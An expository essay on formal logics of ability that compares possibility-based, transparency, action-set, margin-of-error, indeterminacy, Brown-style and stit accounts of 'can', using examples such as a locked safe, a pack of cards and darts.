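# Logics of ability: what an agent can bring about in its situation

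## What it is to be able to do something

Logics of ability are formal theories of what agents can do. They specify when a sentence such as "she can lift the crate" or "the program can solve the puzzle" is true and what follows from it. An ability claim is weaker than a prediction, since someone who can swim may choose not to, but it seems stronger than a claim that something might happen. The subject grew out of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity, in the 1950s. Computer scientists took it up in the 1960s because they wanted programs that choose what to do by working out what they can achieve.

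Suppose a person stands before a safe with a keypad and does not know its four-digit code. The safe locks permanently after three wrong entries. The code is 7304, so entering those digits would open the safe, and the person has no trouble pressing keys. Can they open it?

Both answers have something going for them, because the question runs together four others:

1. Could it happen that the person opens the safe? Yes. Nothing rules out their pressing 7, 3, 0 and 4 in that order.
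2. Does some action guarantee it? An action guarantees a result when the result follows whatever the environment and other agents do. With a sound lock and nobody else in the room, entering 7304 does this, so again yes.
3. Would the person succeed if they tried? Almost certainly not. Three different guesses among 10,000 codes give them three chances in 10,000.
4. Does the person know which action to take? No. They know that some code opens the safe, but there is no code of which they know that it does.

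Small changes to the case change some of these answers but not others. Suppose the lock is worn, and entering the right code either opens it or jams it for good, at random. The safe could still be opened, but no action guarantees it any more, even for someone who knows the code by heart. Suppose instead that the person dreams that the code is 7304 and wakes up convinced of it. Trying would now succeed, but a belief that comes from a lucky dream is hardly knowledge, so the answer to the fourth question is arguably still no.

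The example dates back at least to McCarthy and Hayes (1969), who used a combination safe in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* to bring knowledge into their theory of action. Moore (1980) organised a thesis, *Reasoning About Knowledge and Action*, around it. Ghaderi, Levesque and Lespérance, in *On Joint Ability in the Presence of Sensing*, retell it with a safe that explodes, jams or sets off an alarm at the first wrong number. The limit of three entries has the same purpose as these penalties. Without it, a person could be sure of opening the safe by trying every combination from 0000 to 9999.

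Moore thought it "highly misleading" to claim that someone could open a safe by dialling a combination they did not know. McCarthy and Hayes observed that a man cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he does not know it, but that he could dial that particular string of digits. They concluded that there is no single best notion of "can", and that people use several, sometimes within one sentence. The two views are compatible, because Moore wanted a notion that a planning program could act on, and such a program cannot use a combination it does not have. But if there are several notions, an argument can shift from one to another unnoticed, which is a good reason to define them exactly.

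### Agents, actions, situations and propositions

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a robot or a computer program. An action is something an agent does, such as pressing a key or entering a whole code. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) defines an ability as a power that relates an agent to an action. On this definition, the power to speak French is an ability but the power to understand it is not, because understanding a sentence is not typically something one does. The notion of action is not very sharp, so neither is the definition, but the safe example clearly involves actions.

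A situation is the state of the world at which one judges an ability claim, including the agent's tools, information and opportunities. McCarthy and Hayes defined it more broadly as the complete state of the universe at an instant, but noted that people never describe one completely and only state facts about it. In their notation, result(*p*, *σ*, *s*) is the situation that results when person *p* performs action *σ* in situation *s*. If the safe is shut in *s* and *σ* is the action of entering 7304, then the safe is open in result(*p*, *σ*, *s*). The question about the safe concerns specific ability, which is being in a position to do the thing here and now. General ability covers a range of situations, and a person can have it without being in any of them.

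A proposition is something true or false, such as "the safe is open". Letters like *p*, *q* and φ stand for propositions. The operators of modal logic attach to propositions, but everyday ability claims join a person to a verb, as in "she can open the safe". The philosopher Anthony Kenny rephrased such claims using "bring it about that", so this one becomes "she can bring it about that the safe is open". Able φ will stand for "the agent can bring it about that φ".

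Able φ always belongs to a particular agent, even where the symbol does not name one. Mandelkern (2024), in *The existential theory and Kenny's challenges*, compares "John can stand while Ernie balances on his shoulders" with "Ernie can balance on John's shoulders while John stands". Both sentences describe the same scene and involve nearly the same proposition, but John may have the strength for his part while Ernie lacks the balance for his. Mandelkern also warns that an argument about "can bring it about that" may not carry over to plain "can".

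### Possible worlds, ◇ and □

A possible world is a complete way things could be. The actual world is one of them. In others, the safe has a different code, or nobody ever invented safes. The phrase goes back at least to Leibniz, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds*, but its technical use dates from the middle of the twentieth century. Modal logicians already had rules for reasoning with "necessarily" and "possibly", but no exact account of what makes sentences with those words true. Rudolf Carnap, Jaakko Hintikka, Saul Kripke and others used possible worlds to give one.

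Knowing whether *p* is true is enough to work out whether "not *p*" is true, but it isn't always enough to work out whether "necessarily *p*" is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic* gives the example of "dogs are dogs" and "dogs are pets", which are both true, though only the first is necessarily true. Necessity therefore depends on more than actual truth value, and possible worlds are used to define it. A statement is necessary if it is true in all possible worlds, and possible if it is true in at least one.

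In most uses, not every world is relevant. Rain is possible on Earth as it is, Mandelkern notes, but not on an Earth with the climate of Mars. Logicians therefore add a relation, usually written *R*, which fixes which worlds are open from which: *wRv* means that world *v* is open from world *w*. The possibility operator ◇ and the necessity operator □ then have these definitions:

- ◇φ is true at *w* if and only if φ is true at some world *v* such that *wRv*.
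- □φ is true at *w* if and only if φ is true at every world *v* such that *wRv*.

Each operator can be defined in terms of the other. φ is possible exactly when its negation is not necessary, so ◇φ is equivalent to ¬□¬φ, where ¬ means "not".

Three worlds are enough to show the definitions at work. World 1 is the actual one, and all three are open from it.

| World | What the person does | The safe opens | The safe locks for good | The code is 7304 |
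|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | enters three wrong codes | false | true | true |
| 2 | enters 7304 | true | false | true |
| 3 | walks away | false | false | true |

At world 1, "◇(the safe opens)" is true because the safe opens in world 2, even though it does not open in world 1. "□(the safe opens)" is false because the safe does not open in worlds 1 and 3. "□(the code is 7304)" is true because the code is 7304 in every open world. This depends on which worlds the example includes. If worlds with other codes were open too, the sentence would be false.

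The choice of open worlds can also change what is possible. If we hold fixed the code and the workings of the lock, all three worlds remain. If we also hold fixed the person's three wrong entries, only world 1 remains, so "◇(the safe opens)" becomes false.

A world in this sense normally covers a whole course of events, and a situation is a state within it. Moore deliberately treated the two as the same, so that one set of objects could represent both what an agent knows and what its actions lead to. He acknowledged that this was somewhat nonstandard, but it does no harm as long as one keeps track of which is meant.

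Two principles about ◇ matter for what follows. The first is that whatever is true is possible:

*p* → ◇*p*

The principle *p* → ◇*p* holds whenever each world is open from itself, because any world in which *p* is true is then an open world in which *p* is true. It is the dual of the principle that whatever is necessary is the case, □*p* → *p*. Substituting ¬*p* for *p* in that formula gives □¬*p* → ¬*p*, and contraposing gives *p* → ¬□¬*p*, which is *p* → ◇*p*. The principle fails if ◇ means "it is permitted that", since people do things that nobody permits.

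The second principle concerns "or", for which logicians write ∨:

◇(*p* ∨ *q*) → (◇*p* ∨ ◇*q*)

If it is possible that *p* or *q*, then it is possible that *p* or it is possible that *q*. If "*p* or *q*" is true at some open world, then *p* is true or *q* is true at that world, so there is an open world where *p* is true or one where *q* is true. This holds whichever worlds are open, because ◇ is defined with "some". The corresponding principle fails for □, which is defined with "every". In each of the three worlds above, the safe either locks for good or does not, so the disjunction is necessary, but neither disjunct is.

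If we treat Able φ as ◇φ, the second principle holds for ability too, whichever worlds we count as open. The first also holds if the actual world is open from itself.

### Dispositions, know-how and skill

Abilities resemble dispositions, such as the fragility of a glass or the solubility of salt, in that a thing can have them without ever showing them. But Mandelkern reports a contrast that Kenny took from Aristotle: salt dissolves when put in water, whereas a German speaker in Germany can keep quiet. Some philosophers nevertheless hope to explain abilities as a kind of disposition.

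Know-how is harder to separate from ability. A retired ski instructor with ruined knees may still know how to ski, and teach it well, but be unable to get down the slope. Philosophers disagree about this case, partly because they disagree about whether know-how is knowledge of facts. Logicians tend to avoid the dispute by stipulating a definition. In *Strategically Knowing How*, Fervari, Herzig and colleagues define an agent as knowing how to achieve φ when there is a strategy that the agent knows can ensure φ. This is close to the fourth question about the safe and has little bearing on the ski instructor's case.

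On one common view, a skill is an ability that takes practice to acquire and keep. Moore's example is an expert on piano technique who has never practised and so cannot play. Moore did not think more factual knowledge would help the expert, and he treated skill as a physical precondition of an action, like being next to the safe.

### What depends on the answer

Debates about free will and responsibility often depend on whether someone could have acted otherwise. If a guard failed to free a colleague from a locked vault and had no way to find out the code, it would be odd to blame the guard on the ground that a correct code existed. An exact account of ability helps explain why. It does not settle the dispute about determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Some philosophers argue that if determinism is true, nobody is able to do anything except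 what they actually do.

McCarthy and Hayes faced a practical version of that problem. A program that chooses between actions by comparing their results must be able to do more than one thing, yet the program is deterministic. They defined what the program can achieve by the effects of its possible outputs, leaving aside whatever determines which output it will actually produce.

Whether an agent can carry out a plan also depends on what it knows. In *Ability and Knowing How in the Situation Calculus*, Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000) describe an agent facing two doors, one with a treasure behind it and one with a monster. The plan "go through the door that leads to the treasure" provably reaches the treasure, but an agent that cannot tell the doors apart cannot carry it out. A planner that checks only whether the plan would work will still accept it. Lespérance and colleagues point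 out that the same problem arises in delegation, because people hand a goal only to someone they believe can achieve it.

Claims about what machines can do are at least as ambiguous as claims about what people can do. McCarthy and Hayes listed three things that "the program can achieve φ" might mean, and a computer wired to the keypad of the safe illustrates them. On the weakest reading, some subprogram would achieve φ if it were in memory and running. A single line that sends 7304 to the keypad is such a subprogram, so the computer can open the safe even if the code is nowhere in the machine. The second reading adds that the information in memory implies, by a proof the program can check, that the subprogram would work. A stored record of the code could provide that information. On the third reading, the program's standard problem-solving procedure will find the subprogram once it has φ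 as a goal. A computer could store the code and still fail this condition because its procedure never searches the file that contains it.

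## Why ability is more than possibility

The simplest theory of ability identifies Able φ with ◇φ, so an agent can do something if they do it in some possible world compatible with the relevant facts. Georg Henrik von Wright suggested this in 1951. If Jones can speak German, then it is possible for Jones to make himself understood in German. In a 1976 passage that Mandelkern quotes, David Lewis added that context determines which facts are relevant. Relative to the facts about his larynx and nervous system, Lewis could speak Finnish, whereas an ape could not. But he could not speak it relative to the fact that he had never learnt any, which is relevant when someone needs an interpreter.

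The linguist Angelika Kratzer built a general theory of words like "can" and "must" on the same idea. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan summarise it in *I Believe I Can φ*. Context supplies facts to hold fixed and a ranking of the worlds where those facts hold, and "can" means "in at least one of the best of these worlds". The ranking is useful for sentences such as "I can't come to the party, I have to look after my children". The speaker attends in some worlds, but only by neglecting the children, so those worlds are not among the best. Kaufmann (2026) still presents possibility in some accessible world as the received view of "can".

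Treating ability as a kind of possibility is appealing largely because it covers so many uses of "can". Schwarz (2020), in *Ability and possibility*, points out that one definition fits "hydrangeas can grow here", "can I leave now?" and "Charley can play the piano". The definition also explains why "ought" implies "can", since if someone ought to do something, they do it in the best open worlds, and therefore in at least one open world. Many languages use the same words for ability and for other kinds of possibility, and a theory that gives ability a separate meaning makes this look like a coincidence.

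If ability is only possibility, a chance of succeeding by luck counts as ability. Suppose Susie hits the bullseye once in every thousand throws, more or less at random. She hits it in some worlds compatible with her build and training, so on this view she can hit it. Many people would hesitate to agree. Mandelkern notes that holding more facts fixed to exclude those worlds is no better, because we would then have to say that Susie cannot hit the bullseye while admitting that she might.

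The safe from the previous section is an even harder case for treating ability as possibility. The person in front of it can enter 7304. If we hold the code and the lock fixed, they enter 7304 in exactly the worlds in which they open the safe, so no choice of open worlds makes entering 7304 possible and opening the safe impossible. Schwarz has a version in which even the code cannot vary. Cyril does not know the first ten digits of π, but he can recite the sequence 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 9, 2, 6, 5, 3. In every possible world, anybody who recites that sequence recites the first ten digits of π, and vice versa.

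### Success without ability

In 1976 Anthony Kenny argued that ability does not obey the laws of possibility at all. One of his targets was the principle that doing something implies being able to do it, which philosophers often call Success:

*p* → Able *p*

A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime and be unable to repeat it. Kenny said that he could not spell "seize", because he never knew whether the *e* or the *i* came first, but that he guessed right half the time. Pope Pius XII gave American servicemen speeches in English that he had learnt by heart, although he could not speak English in the normal sense. Kenny allowed that one performance can sometimes prove an ability if the feat is too difficult for luck, such as pushing one's wife in a wheelbarrow along a tightrope across Niagara Falls. But a law of logic would need every performance to prove an ability.

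Kenny also rejected ◇◇*p* → ◇*p*, which for ability means that anyone who can acquire an ability already has it. For example, an applicant to a German department may be able to learn German in three years without being able to speak it now.

Neither argument rules out ◇ altogether, because some good modal logics lack these principles. For example, *p* → ◇*p* fails if some world is not open from itself. But it is hard to see what this would mean for ability. If the open worlds are those that share certain facts with the actual world, the actual world is always one of them. Mandelkern concludes that Success can fail only if we hold fixed something that is not a fact.

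### The pack of cards

Kenny's other argument does not depend on which worlds are open. Take an ordinary pack of cards, face down. Asked to pick a card that is red or black, anyone can do it. Asked to pick a red one, they can only hope, and the same goes for a black one. So this principle, which we can call Distribution, seems to fail:

Able(*p* ∨ *q*) → (Able *p* ∨ Able *q*)

Whichever worlds are open, ◇ obeys Distribution, the principle that ◇(*p* ∨ *q*) implies ◇*p* ∨ ◇*q*. If *p* ∨ *q* is true at some world *v* open from *w*, then *p* or *q* is true at *v*, so ◇*p* or ◇*q* is true at *w*. This argument does not require *R*, the relation that determines which worlds are open, to be reflexive or transitive. Distribution therefore holds even in the weakest logic of this kind, so giving up further principles about ◇ cannot invalidate it.

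The same is true of ◇*p* → ◇(*p* ∨ *q*), which Kenny also rejected. The President of the United States has the power to bring it about that Moscow is destroyed, but nobody has the power to bring it about that Moscow either is or is not destroyed. Mandelkern finds this convincing for "can bring it about that" but less clearly convincing for plain "can".

Replacing ◇ with □ doesn't work because, as the linguist Nadathur observes, a golfer need not always make a hole in one to be able to make one. Kenny considered reading □ as "in every world where the agent exercises all their abilities", but there are no such worlds. If John can smoke and can also refrain, he would have to do both in such a world. Kenny suggested separating possibility from action, so that "I can bring it about that *p*" becomes ◇D*p*, where D means "I bring it about that". Mark Brown took up the idea in 1988, and Mandelkern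 quotes his requirement that success be at least reliable in *Week 2* (2024).

The evidence about "or" is open to question, because "Mary can hit the top or the bottom of the board" sounds like a claim that she can choose, which an inexpert player would not make. Willer's *Two Puzzles about Ability Can* therefore leaves out the word "or". Mary can hit the board, but she cannot hit the top half and cannot hit the lower half, even though hitting the board amounts to hitting one half or the other. So the inference from "can hit the board" to "can hit the top half or can hit the lower half" fails for Mary. The same inference holds with "might", since if Mary might hit the board, she might hit the top half or she might hit the lower half. It also holds with "can" when the subject is the dart, since if the dart can hit the board, it can hit one of the halves. This is good evidence that the failure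 has something to do with agents.

### Excluding accidents

Schwarz keeps ◇ but changes what it applies to, arguing that context can restrict what counts as doing something. When people deny that Tallulah can move her paralysed left arm, they do not count moving it with her right hand. When they ask whether Charley can play the piano, pressing a few keys is not enough. Context can also exclude doing something by accident.

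This gives "can" two readings. An agent can φ *effectively* if they φ in some open world, in any way. They can φ *transparently* if, in some open world, they φ as a result of a decision that gives them good reason to believe they will φ, provided that φ-ing is under their control. The person at the safe can open it in the effective sense but not the transparent one, because deciding to enter 7304 gives them no reason to expect the safe to open.

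The proviso deals with false beliefs. Dotty wrongly thinks that the only door in a room is locked. She can still open it, because she knows what to do if opening it is possible. If the room instead has three doors, only one of them unlocked, and an alarm that locks that door after the first wrong attempt, she can leave only by luck.

The card and dart examples are no longer a problem, because somebody can have good reason to expect a red or black card without having good reason to expect either a red one in particular or a black one in particular. In symbols, the sentence is now ◇T(*p* ∨ *q*) instead of ◇(*p* ∨ *q*), where T means "transparently", and Distribution does not apply inside T. This is very close to Kenny's ◇D*p*. The formula keeps the possibility operator, but T distinguishes ability from luck.

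T is also about reasons for belief rather than skill. If a time-traveller tells a novice that her next dart will hit the bullseye, she acquires the transparent ability to hit it, a consequence Schwarz accepts. A more awkward result is that "Maisy wasn't able to open the safe, but she did open it" should sound fine on the transparent reading, but it doesn't. Schwarz discusses several linguistic mechanisms that might explain this but doesn't choose between them.

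### Possible actions and inexact aim

Willer instead has "can" range over actions, and represents each action by the set of worlds that might result from it. Consider three worlds: in *t* Mary's dart hits the top half of the board, in *l* it hits the lower half, and in *m* it misses. The set {*t*, *l*} is available to Mary, but {*t*} and {*l*} are not, because her aim is too poor. An agent can φ if φ is true throughout at least one available set. Mary can therefore hit the board, but she can't hit the top half and she can't hit the lower half.

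This blocks the proof of Distribution, because "*p* or *q*" can be true at every world in a set even if neither *p* nor *q* is true at every world in it. At a single world, "*p* or *q*" is true only if one of them is. Willer uses sets with one world each for "might" and "may", so Distribution holds for them.

Willer also wants to explain free choice, the effect by which "we can speak Dutch or French with each other" suggests that we can speak either. He treats a sentence as an instruction for updating information, and an "or" instruction as one that can be carried out by following either part. "Can" requires that every way of carrying out the instruction leave at least one possibility, so when "or" joins two descriptions of actions, both parts have to meet this requirement. When "or" describes one result that could come about in two ways, as with the dartboard, only the whole has to meet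 it.

Negation needs its own rule. If "Mary cannot hit the bullseye" meant only that no available action guarantees a bullseye, it would sound fine to add "but she might", and it does not. Willer's rule for "cannot" therefore requires that no available action even allow a bullseye. A mediocre player has an available action that allows a bullseye but none that guarantees one, so neither "can" nor "cannot" meets its condition. The account also counts an action as available only if the agent understands well enough how to achieve the outcome, but Willer declines to say what such understanding consists in.

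Fusco (2020), in *Agential Free Choice*, models poor aim more exactly. The dartboard is a row of narrow tiles numbered by the integers. A player with margin of error δ who aims at tile *i* may hit any tile *j* with |*i* − *j*| ≤ δ. The player can bring about a result if they can aim at some tile and get that result wherever the dart lands within the margin.

With δ = 1, a player who aims at tile 4 may hit 3, 4 or 5. The number they hit is certain to be even or odd, but they cannot ensure that it is even or ensure that it is odd. With δ = 2, a player can ensure hitting a composite number by aiming at 50, because 48 through 52 are all composite. They cannot ensure hitting a prime anywhere between 46 and 54, where the only primes are 47 and 53.

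Fusco's account of "or" starts from sentences like "Al knows whether Eve had an apple or a pear". If Eve had a pear, this means that Al knows she had a pear. In the same way, "*p* or *q*" under "can" stands for whichever of the two actually happens. Since either might happen, a player who can hit "composite or prime" must be able to ensure each of them, which in this stretch of the board requires a margin of zero. So "I can hit composite or prime" does not follow from "I can hit composite", which answers one of Kenny's objections. The resulting logic is more complicated, and "not" also needs a new rule so that "I can't hit composite or prime" still implies that I can hit neither.

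Fusco's model leaves out ignorance. She accepts a verdict from earlier work by Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan that John can go to the basement in a lift whose basement and first-floor buttons have crossed wires. He can do so because one of the buttons would take him there, even though he would press the wrong one. By the same reasoning, the person at the safe can open it, and anyone can pick a red card if the order of the pack is fixed. Kenny treated his cards and his dartboard as the same kind of example, but information would help someone pick a red card and wouldn't improve a bad aim.

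### Before and after the throw

In *Does Success Entail Ability?*, Boylan returns to the lucky throw and finds that our judgements about it depend on when we make them. Before the throw, a terrible player who says "I can hit the bullseye" claims too much. After a lucky hit, it is hard to deny that the player was able to hit it. It never sounds right to say "I can't hit the bullseye on this shot, but I will".

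These judgements are hard to reconcile. The inference from "can't" to "won't" is the contrapositive of Success, so the two are equivalent in classical logic. But Success has absurd results. Suppose the board is divided into a million numbered regions and the player never misses the board. They will hit region 1, or region 2, and so on. By Success, there is then some particular region that they can hit, which is not believable if the player is bad.

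Boylan's solution is that the future is open and the past is settled. An action settles φ if φ is true in every world that agrees with ours up to now and in which the agent performs the action. "I can φ" is then

- true if some available action settles that I φ,
- false if every available action settles that I do not φ,
- indeterminate otherwise.

An expert with a reliable shot can hit the bullseye, and someone whose every throw misses the board cannot. For most players, it is indeterminate whether they can. If such a player is about to hit the bullseye, "I will" is true but "I can" is not, so Success, the principle that "will" implies "can", fails. "Can't" still implies "won't", because if every available action guarantees a miss, the player will miss whichever one they choose. Once the dart has hit the bullseye, the outcome is settled, and "I was able to" is true.

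This is a version of the conditional analysis, on which to be able to do something is to succeed if one tries. It requires a third truth value and generous assumptions about context. For example, someone who says "I can pick you up from work" could have a breakdown on the way, so Boylan has to say that we normally ignore such worlds. In the safe example, the account gives different results depending on how we describe the options, because entering 7304 settles that the safe opens, whereas trying to open the safe does not. The account also implies that Kenny's darts player was able to hit the bull, though only in retrospect.

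The table compares the theories on the main observations.

| Observation | Simple possibility | Schwarz, transparent reading | Willer | Fusco | Boylan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coming fluke does not make "she can" true | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Mary can hit the board but cannot choose which half | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "She can't, but she will" sounds wrong | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
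| "She did, so she was able to" sounds right | yes | no | no | not treated | yes |
| "Can speak Dutch or French" suggests both | needs extra rules | needs extra rules | yes | yes | not treated |
| Not knowing the code makes "can open the safe" false | no | yes | yes | no | depends on the options |

### Does "can" have a separate sense of control?

A simpler response to the lucky throw is that "can" is ambiguous. Alfred Mele distinguishes simple ability from intentional ability. People have the simple ability to do whatever they in fact do, while intentional ability requires some control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a fair die. Someone who rolls a six had the simple ability to roll it, but not the intentional ability. How much control intentional ability requires is disputed, and it may be a matter of degree. If Mele is right, Success holds for simple ability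 but fails for intentional ability, and Kenny's examples are about intentional ability.

Mandelkern (2024), in *Probabilities, Free Will*, doubts that "can" has a separate sense that means control, pointing out that it sounds incoherent to say that Susie can't hit the bullseye but might try and succeed. If "can" had such a sense, the remark should have a reading on which it is plainly true, since Susie might succeed by luck. By contrast, "Al isn't permitted to hit the bullseye, but he might" does have a true reading and sounds fine.

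Mandelkern (2023), in *Chance, ability, and control*, adds evidence from probability. If one claim entails another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. Suppose Susie is about to try to hit a bullseye and has a one in a thousand chance of succeeding. If trying and succeeding entails ability, the probability that she is able to hit it is at least one in a thousand. If ability requires control, and we know she has none, that probability is zero. Mandelkern argues that people's judgements about such cases favour the view that success entails ability.

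That conclusion also has a drawback, because someone who accepts Success must accept that the bad player with the numbered board can hit some particular region. In an earlier theory, Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan accept Distribution for specific abilities and try to soften the result by saying that neither "I can hit the top half" nor "I can hit the bottom half" is definitely true, even though one of them is. Boylan now thinks this fails, because once the player tries, the throw makes one of the two definitely true.

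Santorio, in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*, tries to keep simple possibility by adding a presupposition, something that speakers take for granted whether they assert a sentence or deny it. On this account, saying that someone can do something presupposes, roughly, that some state of theirs is causally sufficient for it. If so, we can explain why speakers are reluctant to say either that Susie can hit the bullseye or that she can't without giving "can" a second meaning.

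## Ability as having an action that guarantees the result

If ability requires control, a theory of ability has to define control. The most demanding definition requires that the agent can guarantee the result. Mark Brown proposed in *On the logic of ability* (1988) that an agent can bring about a result if some action open to them would ensure it.

An action rarely settles every detail of what follows. Someone who enters a code settles which keys go down, but not how long the lock takes to respond. Brown therefore represented an action by the set of all worlds that might result from it. The relation *R* leads from a world to single worlds, whereas Brown's relation leads from a world to sets of worlds, one for each thing the agent might do:

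- Able φ is true at *w* if and only if, for at least one set of worlds related to *w*, φ is true at every world in the set.

The definition combines the "some" of ◇ with the "every" of □, as does Willer's theory of "can". Brown also had a weaker operator, which replaces "every" with a second "some". *Dynamic Modality in a Possible Worlds Framework*, an essay on this logic, reads this operator as "might bring it about". A hopeless darts player might bring it about that the dart hits the bull, but cannot reliably do so.

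The definition is easier to understand as a table. Each row is an action, each column is a circumstance outside the agent's control, and each cell is the world that results from the two together. Able φ is true if φ holds in every cell of at least one row. In Kenny's card example, suppose the top card of the pack may be red or black.

| Pack | Action | Top card is red | Top card is black |
|---|---|---|---|
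| Face down | take the top card | red | black |
| Face up | take a red card | red | red |
| Face up | take a black card | black | black |

When the cards are face down, there is one row. "Red or black" is true in every column of that row, but "red" is false in the second column and "black" is false in the first. The picker can therefore guarantee a card that is red or black, but can't guarantee a red card and can't guarantee a black one. When the cards are face up, there are two rows. One guarantees red and the other guarantees black, but neither guarantees both, because the picker takes only one card.

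We could instead count 52 actions in the face-down case, one for each position in the pack. If the columns are the possible orders of the pack, every row still contains both colours, so no action guarantees a red card. But if we hold the actual order fixed, there is only one column, and half of the rows guarantee a red card, though the picker doesn't know which. So, as with the safe, whether ignorance removes ability on Brown's definition depends on which columns we use.

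### Which inferences hold

Let □φ mean that φ is true in every cell of the table and ◇φ that it is true in at least one. If the agent has at least one action and every action has some result, these principles hold:

- If ψ follows logically from φ, then Able φ implies Able ψ. A row that guarantees φ also guarantees ψ.
- Able φ → ◇φ. A guaranteed result is a possible one.
- (Able φ ∧ □ψ) → Able(φ ∧ ψ), where ∧ means "and". Whatever is true in every cell is true along the row that guarantees φ.

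Several others fail:

| Inference that fails | Countermodel |
|---|---|
| Able(*p* ∨ *q*) → (Able *p* ∨ Able *q*) | Face down: the only row guarantees "red or black" but neither colour. |
| (Able *p* ∧ Able *q*) → Able(*p* ∧ *q*) | Face up: one row guarantees red and another black, but none guarantees both. |
| *p* → Able *p* | Face down, and the card turns out to be red: the picker got a red card but had no action that guaranteed one. |
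| ¬Able ¬*p* → Able *p* | Face down: the picker can't guarantee a card that isn't red, and can't guarantee a red one either. |
| Able *p* → ¬Able ¬*p* | Face up: the picker can guarantee a red card and can also guarantee a card that isn't red. |
| Able Able *p* → Able *p* | At world 1 the only action is to take a German course, which leads to world 2. At world 2 the only action is to speak German, which leads to world 3. "The agent speaks German" is true only at world 3, so at world 1 the agent can become able to speak German but can't speak it yet. |

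Of the first two principles, ◇ obeys only the first and □ only the second. Ability obeys neither, so neither standard operator can represent it.

### Seeing to it that

Stit theory, the theory of "seeing to it that", is the most direct answer to Kenny's claim that ability is not a kind of possibility, because it builds Brown's pattern from two ordinary modal operators. *Doing Without Action Types* traces the theory to a series of papers by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu. *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency* (Belnap 1991) counts a logic as modal if its grammar has an intensional construct that turns sentences into sentences, and "the agent sees to it that φ" is such a construct.

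The theory pictures time as a tree. At any moment there is one past but many possible futures, and a history is one complete path through the tree. The agent's choice at a moment divides the histories that pass through it into groups, one for each option. When the agent takes an option, the history that unfolds will be one from that group, but the agent doesn't choose which one. The two operators are then:

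- [stit]φ is true at a history if φ is true at every history in the same group.
- ◇φ is true if φ is true at some history that passes through the moment.

Stit theorists, following John Horty and Belnap, define ability as ◇[stit]φ, meaning that it is possible that the agent sees to it that φ. The agent's available actions divide the possible histories into groups, which correspond to the rows of the table. Each history belongs to exactly one group, whereas Brown's sets may overlap and may leave some possibilities out.

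Both operators are standard, since [stit] is a □ restricted to histories in the same group. As with Schwarz's T, the cards cause no difficulty, because the "or" in ◇[stit](*p* ∨ *q*) is under the inner operator, where Distribution does not apply. So Kenny was right that no single ◇ can express ability, but this doesn't prevent modal logic from expressing it. His suggestion, ◇D*p*, already had the right form, and stit theory adds a truth condition for D.

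The theory also helps with lucky success. Suppose a beginner's tee shot happens to go into the hole. This was possible, since it happened, but the beginner did not see to it, because in other histories in the same group the ball lands in a bunker. So *p* → Able *p* fails, while [stit]*p* → Able *p* holds. People who want to say both that the beginner could do it and that they couldn't may be thinking of ◇*p* when they say "could" and ◇[stit]*p* when they say "couldn't".

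### Results that would happen anyway

The principle that Able φ implies Able ψ whenever ψ follows from φ has strange consequences. The essay on Brown's logic adapts an example from the philosopher Benjamin Schnieder. Susan, a good shot, stands with a gun in front of Tim, the last Tasmanian tiger. She can bring it about that the Tasmanian tiger is extinct. In her situation, that amounts to bringing it about that Tim is dead and all other Tasmanian tigers are dead. By the principle, she can then bring it about that all the other Tasmanian tigers are dead, although she had no part in their deaths.

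The essay's other example is less persuasive. Suppose the smallest movement I can control takes my arm from *a* to *b*, and *c* is a point between them. Moving from *a* to *b* involves moving from *a* to *c*, so the principle implies that I can bring it about that my arm moves from *a* to *c*. This sounds false only if it means that I can stop at *c*, which the principle doesn't imply.

What is odd about the tigers is that nothing Susan does makes a difference to the dead ones. The simplest version of stit has the same problem. The course notes *Session 9* give the example of rain that falls on every history. The agent "sees to it" that it rains, because it rains on every history in whatever group the agent chooses. The notes then introduce the deliberative version of the operator, which adds a condition:

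- [dstit]φ is true if [stit]φ and ◇¬φ are both true.

With this operator, nobody can see to it that it rains when rain is already certain, and Susan cannot bring about the deaths of the other tigers. She can still bring about the extinction of the species, provided Tim survives on some history. The principle about consequences now holds only for consequences that are not already certain. As Kenny wanted, nobody can bring it about that Moscow is destroyed or is not destroyed, since this is true on every history.

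Dag Elgesem makes the same requirement an axiom in a logic of "bringing it about", which Governatori and Rotolo (2005), in *On the Axiomatisation of Elgesem's Logic of Agency and Ability*, set out and correct. The logic has an operator E, for "the agent brings it about that", and an ability operator, for which we can keep writing Able. With ⊤ for a sentence that is true in every world, the axioms are:

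1. ¬Able ⊤: nobody can bring about what is unavoidable.
2. (Eφ ∧ Eψ) → E(φ ∧ ψ).
3. Eφ → φ.
4. Eφ → Able φ.

Logically equivalent sentences can also replace each other after E and after Able. Given this rule and the first axiom, Elgesem cannot accept that someone who can bring about φ ∧ ψ can bring about each conjunct. An agent who can bring about φ can bring about the equivalent φ ∧ ⊤, and would therefore be able to bring about ⊤, which the first axiom forbids. No agent could then bring about anything. Any logic that bans unavoidable results has to restrict the principle about consequences in a similar way, as deliberative stit does.

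Elgesem's models use a function *f* instead of rows and columns. Given a goal and a world, *f* picks out the worlds where the agent realises the ability to reach that goal. Able φ is true at *w* if *f* picks out at least one world for the goal φ, and Eφ is true if *w* itself is among them. This is weaker than a guarantee, because the agent's action must be necessary for the result but may not be enough without favourable circumstances. By the fourth axiom, bringing something about implies the ability to do so, so whether the lucky darts player is able to hit the bull depends on whether we say the player brought it about.

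Governatori and Rotolo found that the axioms do not capture everything that is true in Elgesem's models. In these models nobody can bring about a contradiction, ⊥, because *f* can pick out only worlds where the goal is true, and ⊥ is true in none. But ¬Able ⊥ does not follow from the axioms. To prove this, they used a different kind of model, in which each world has one list of the propositions the agent can bring about and another of those the agent does bring about. Their model has a single world, where the first list contains only ⊥ and the second is empty. The first axiom is true there because ⊤ is not on the first list, and the other three are true because the agent brings about nothing, but Able ⊥ is also true.

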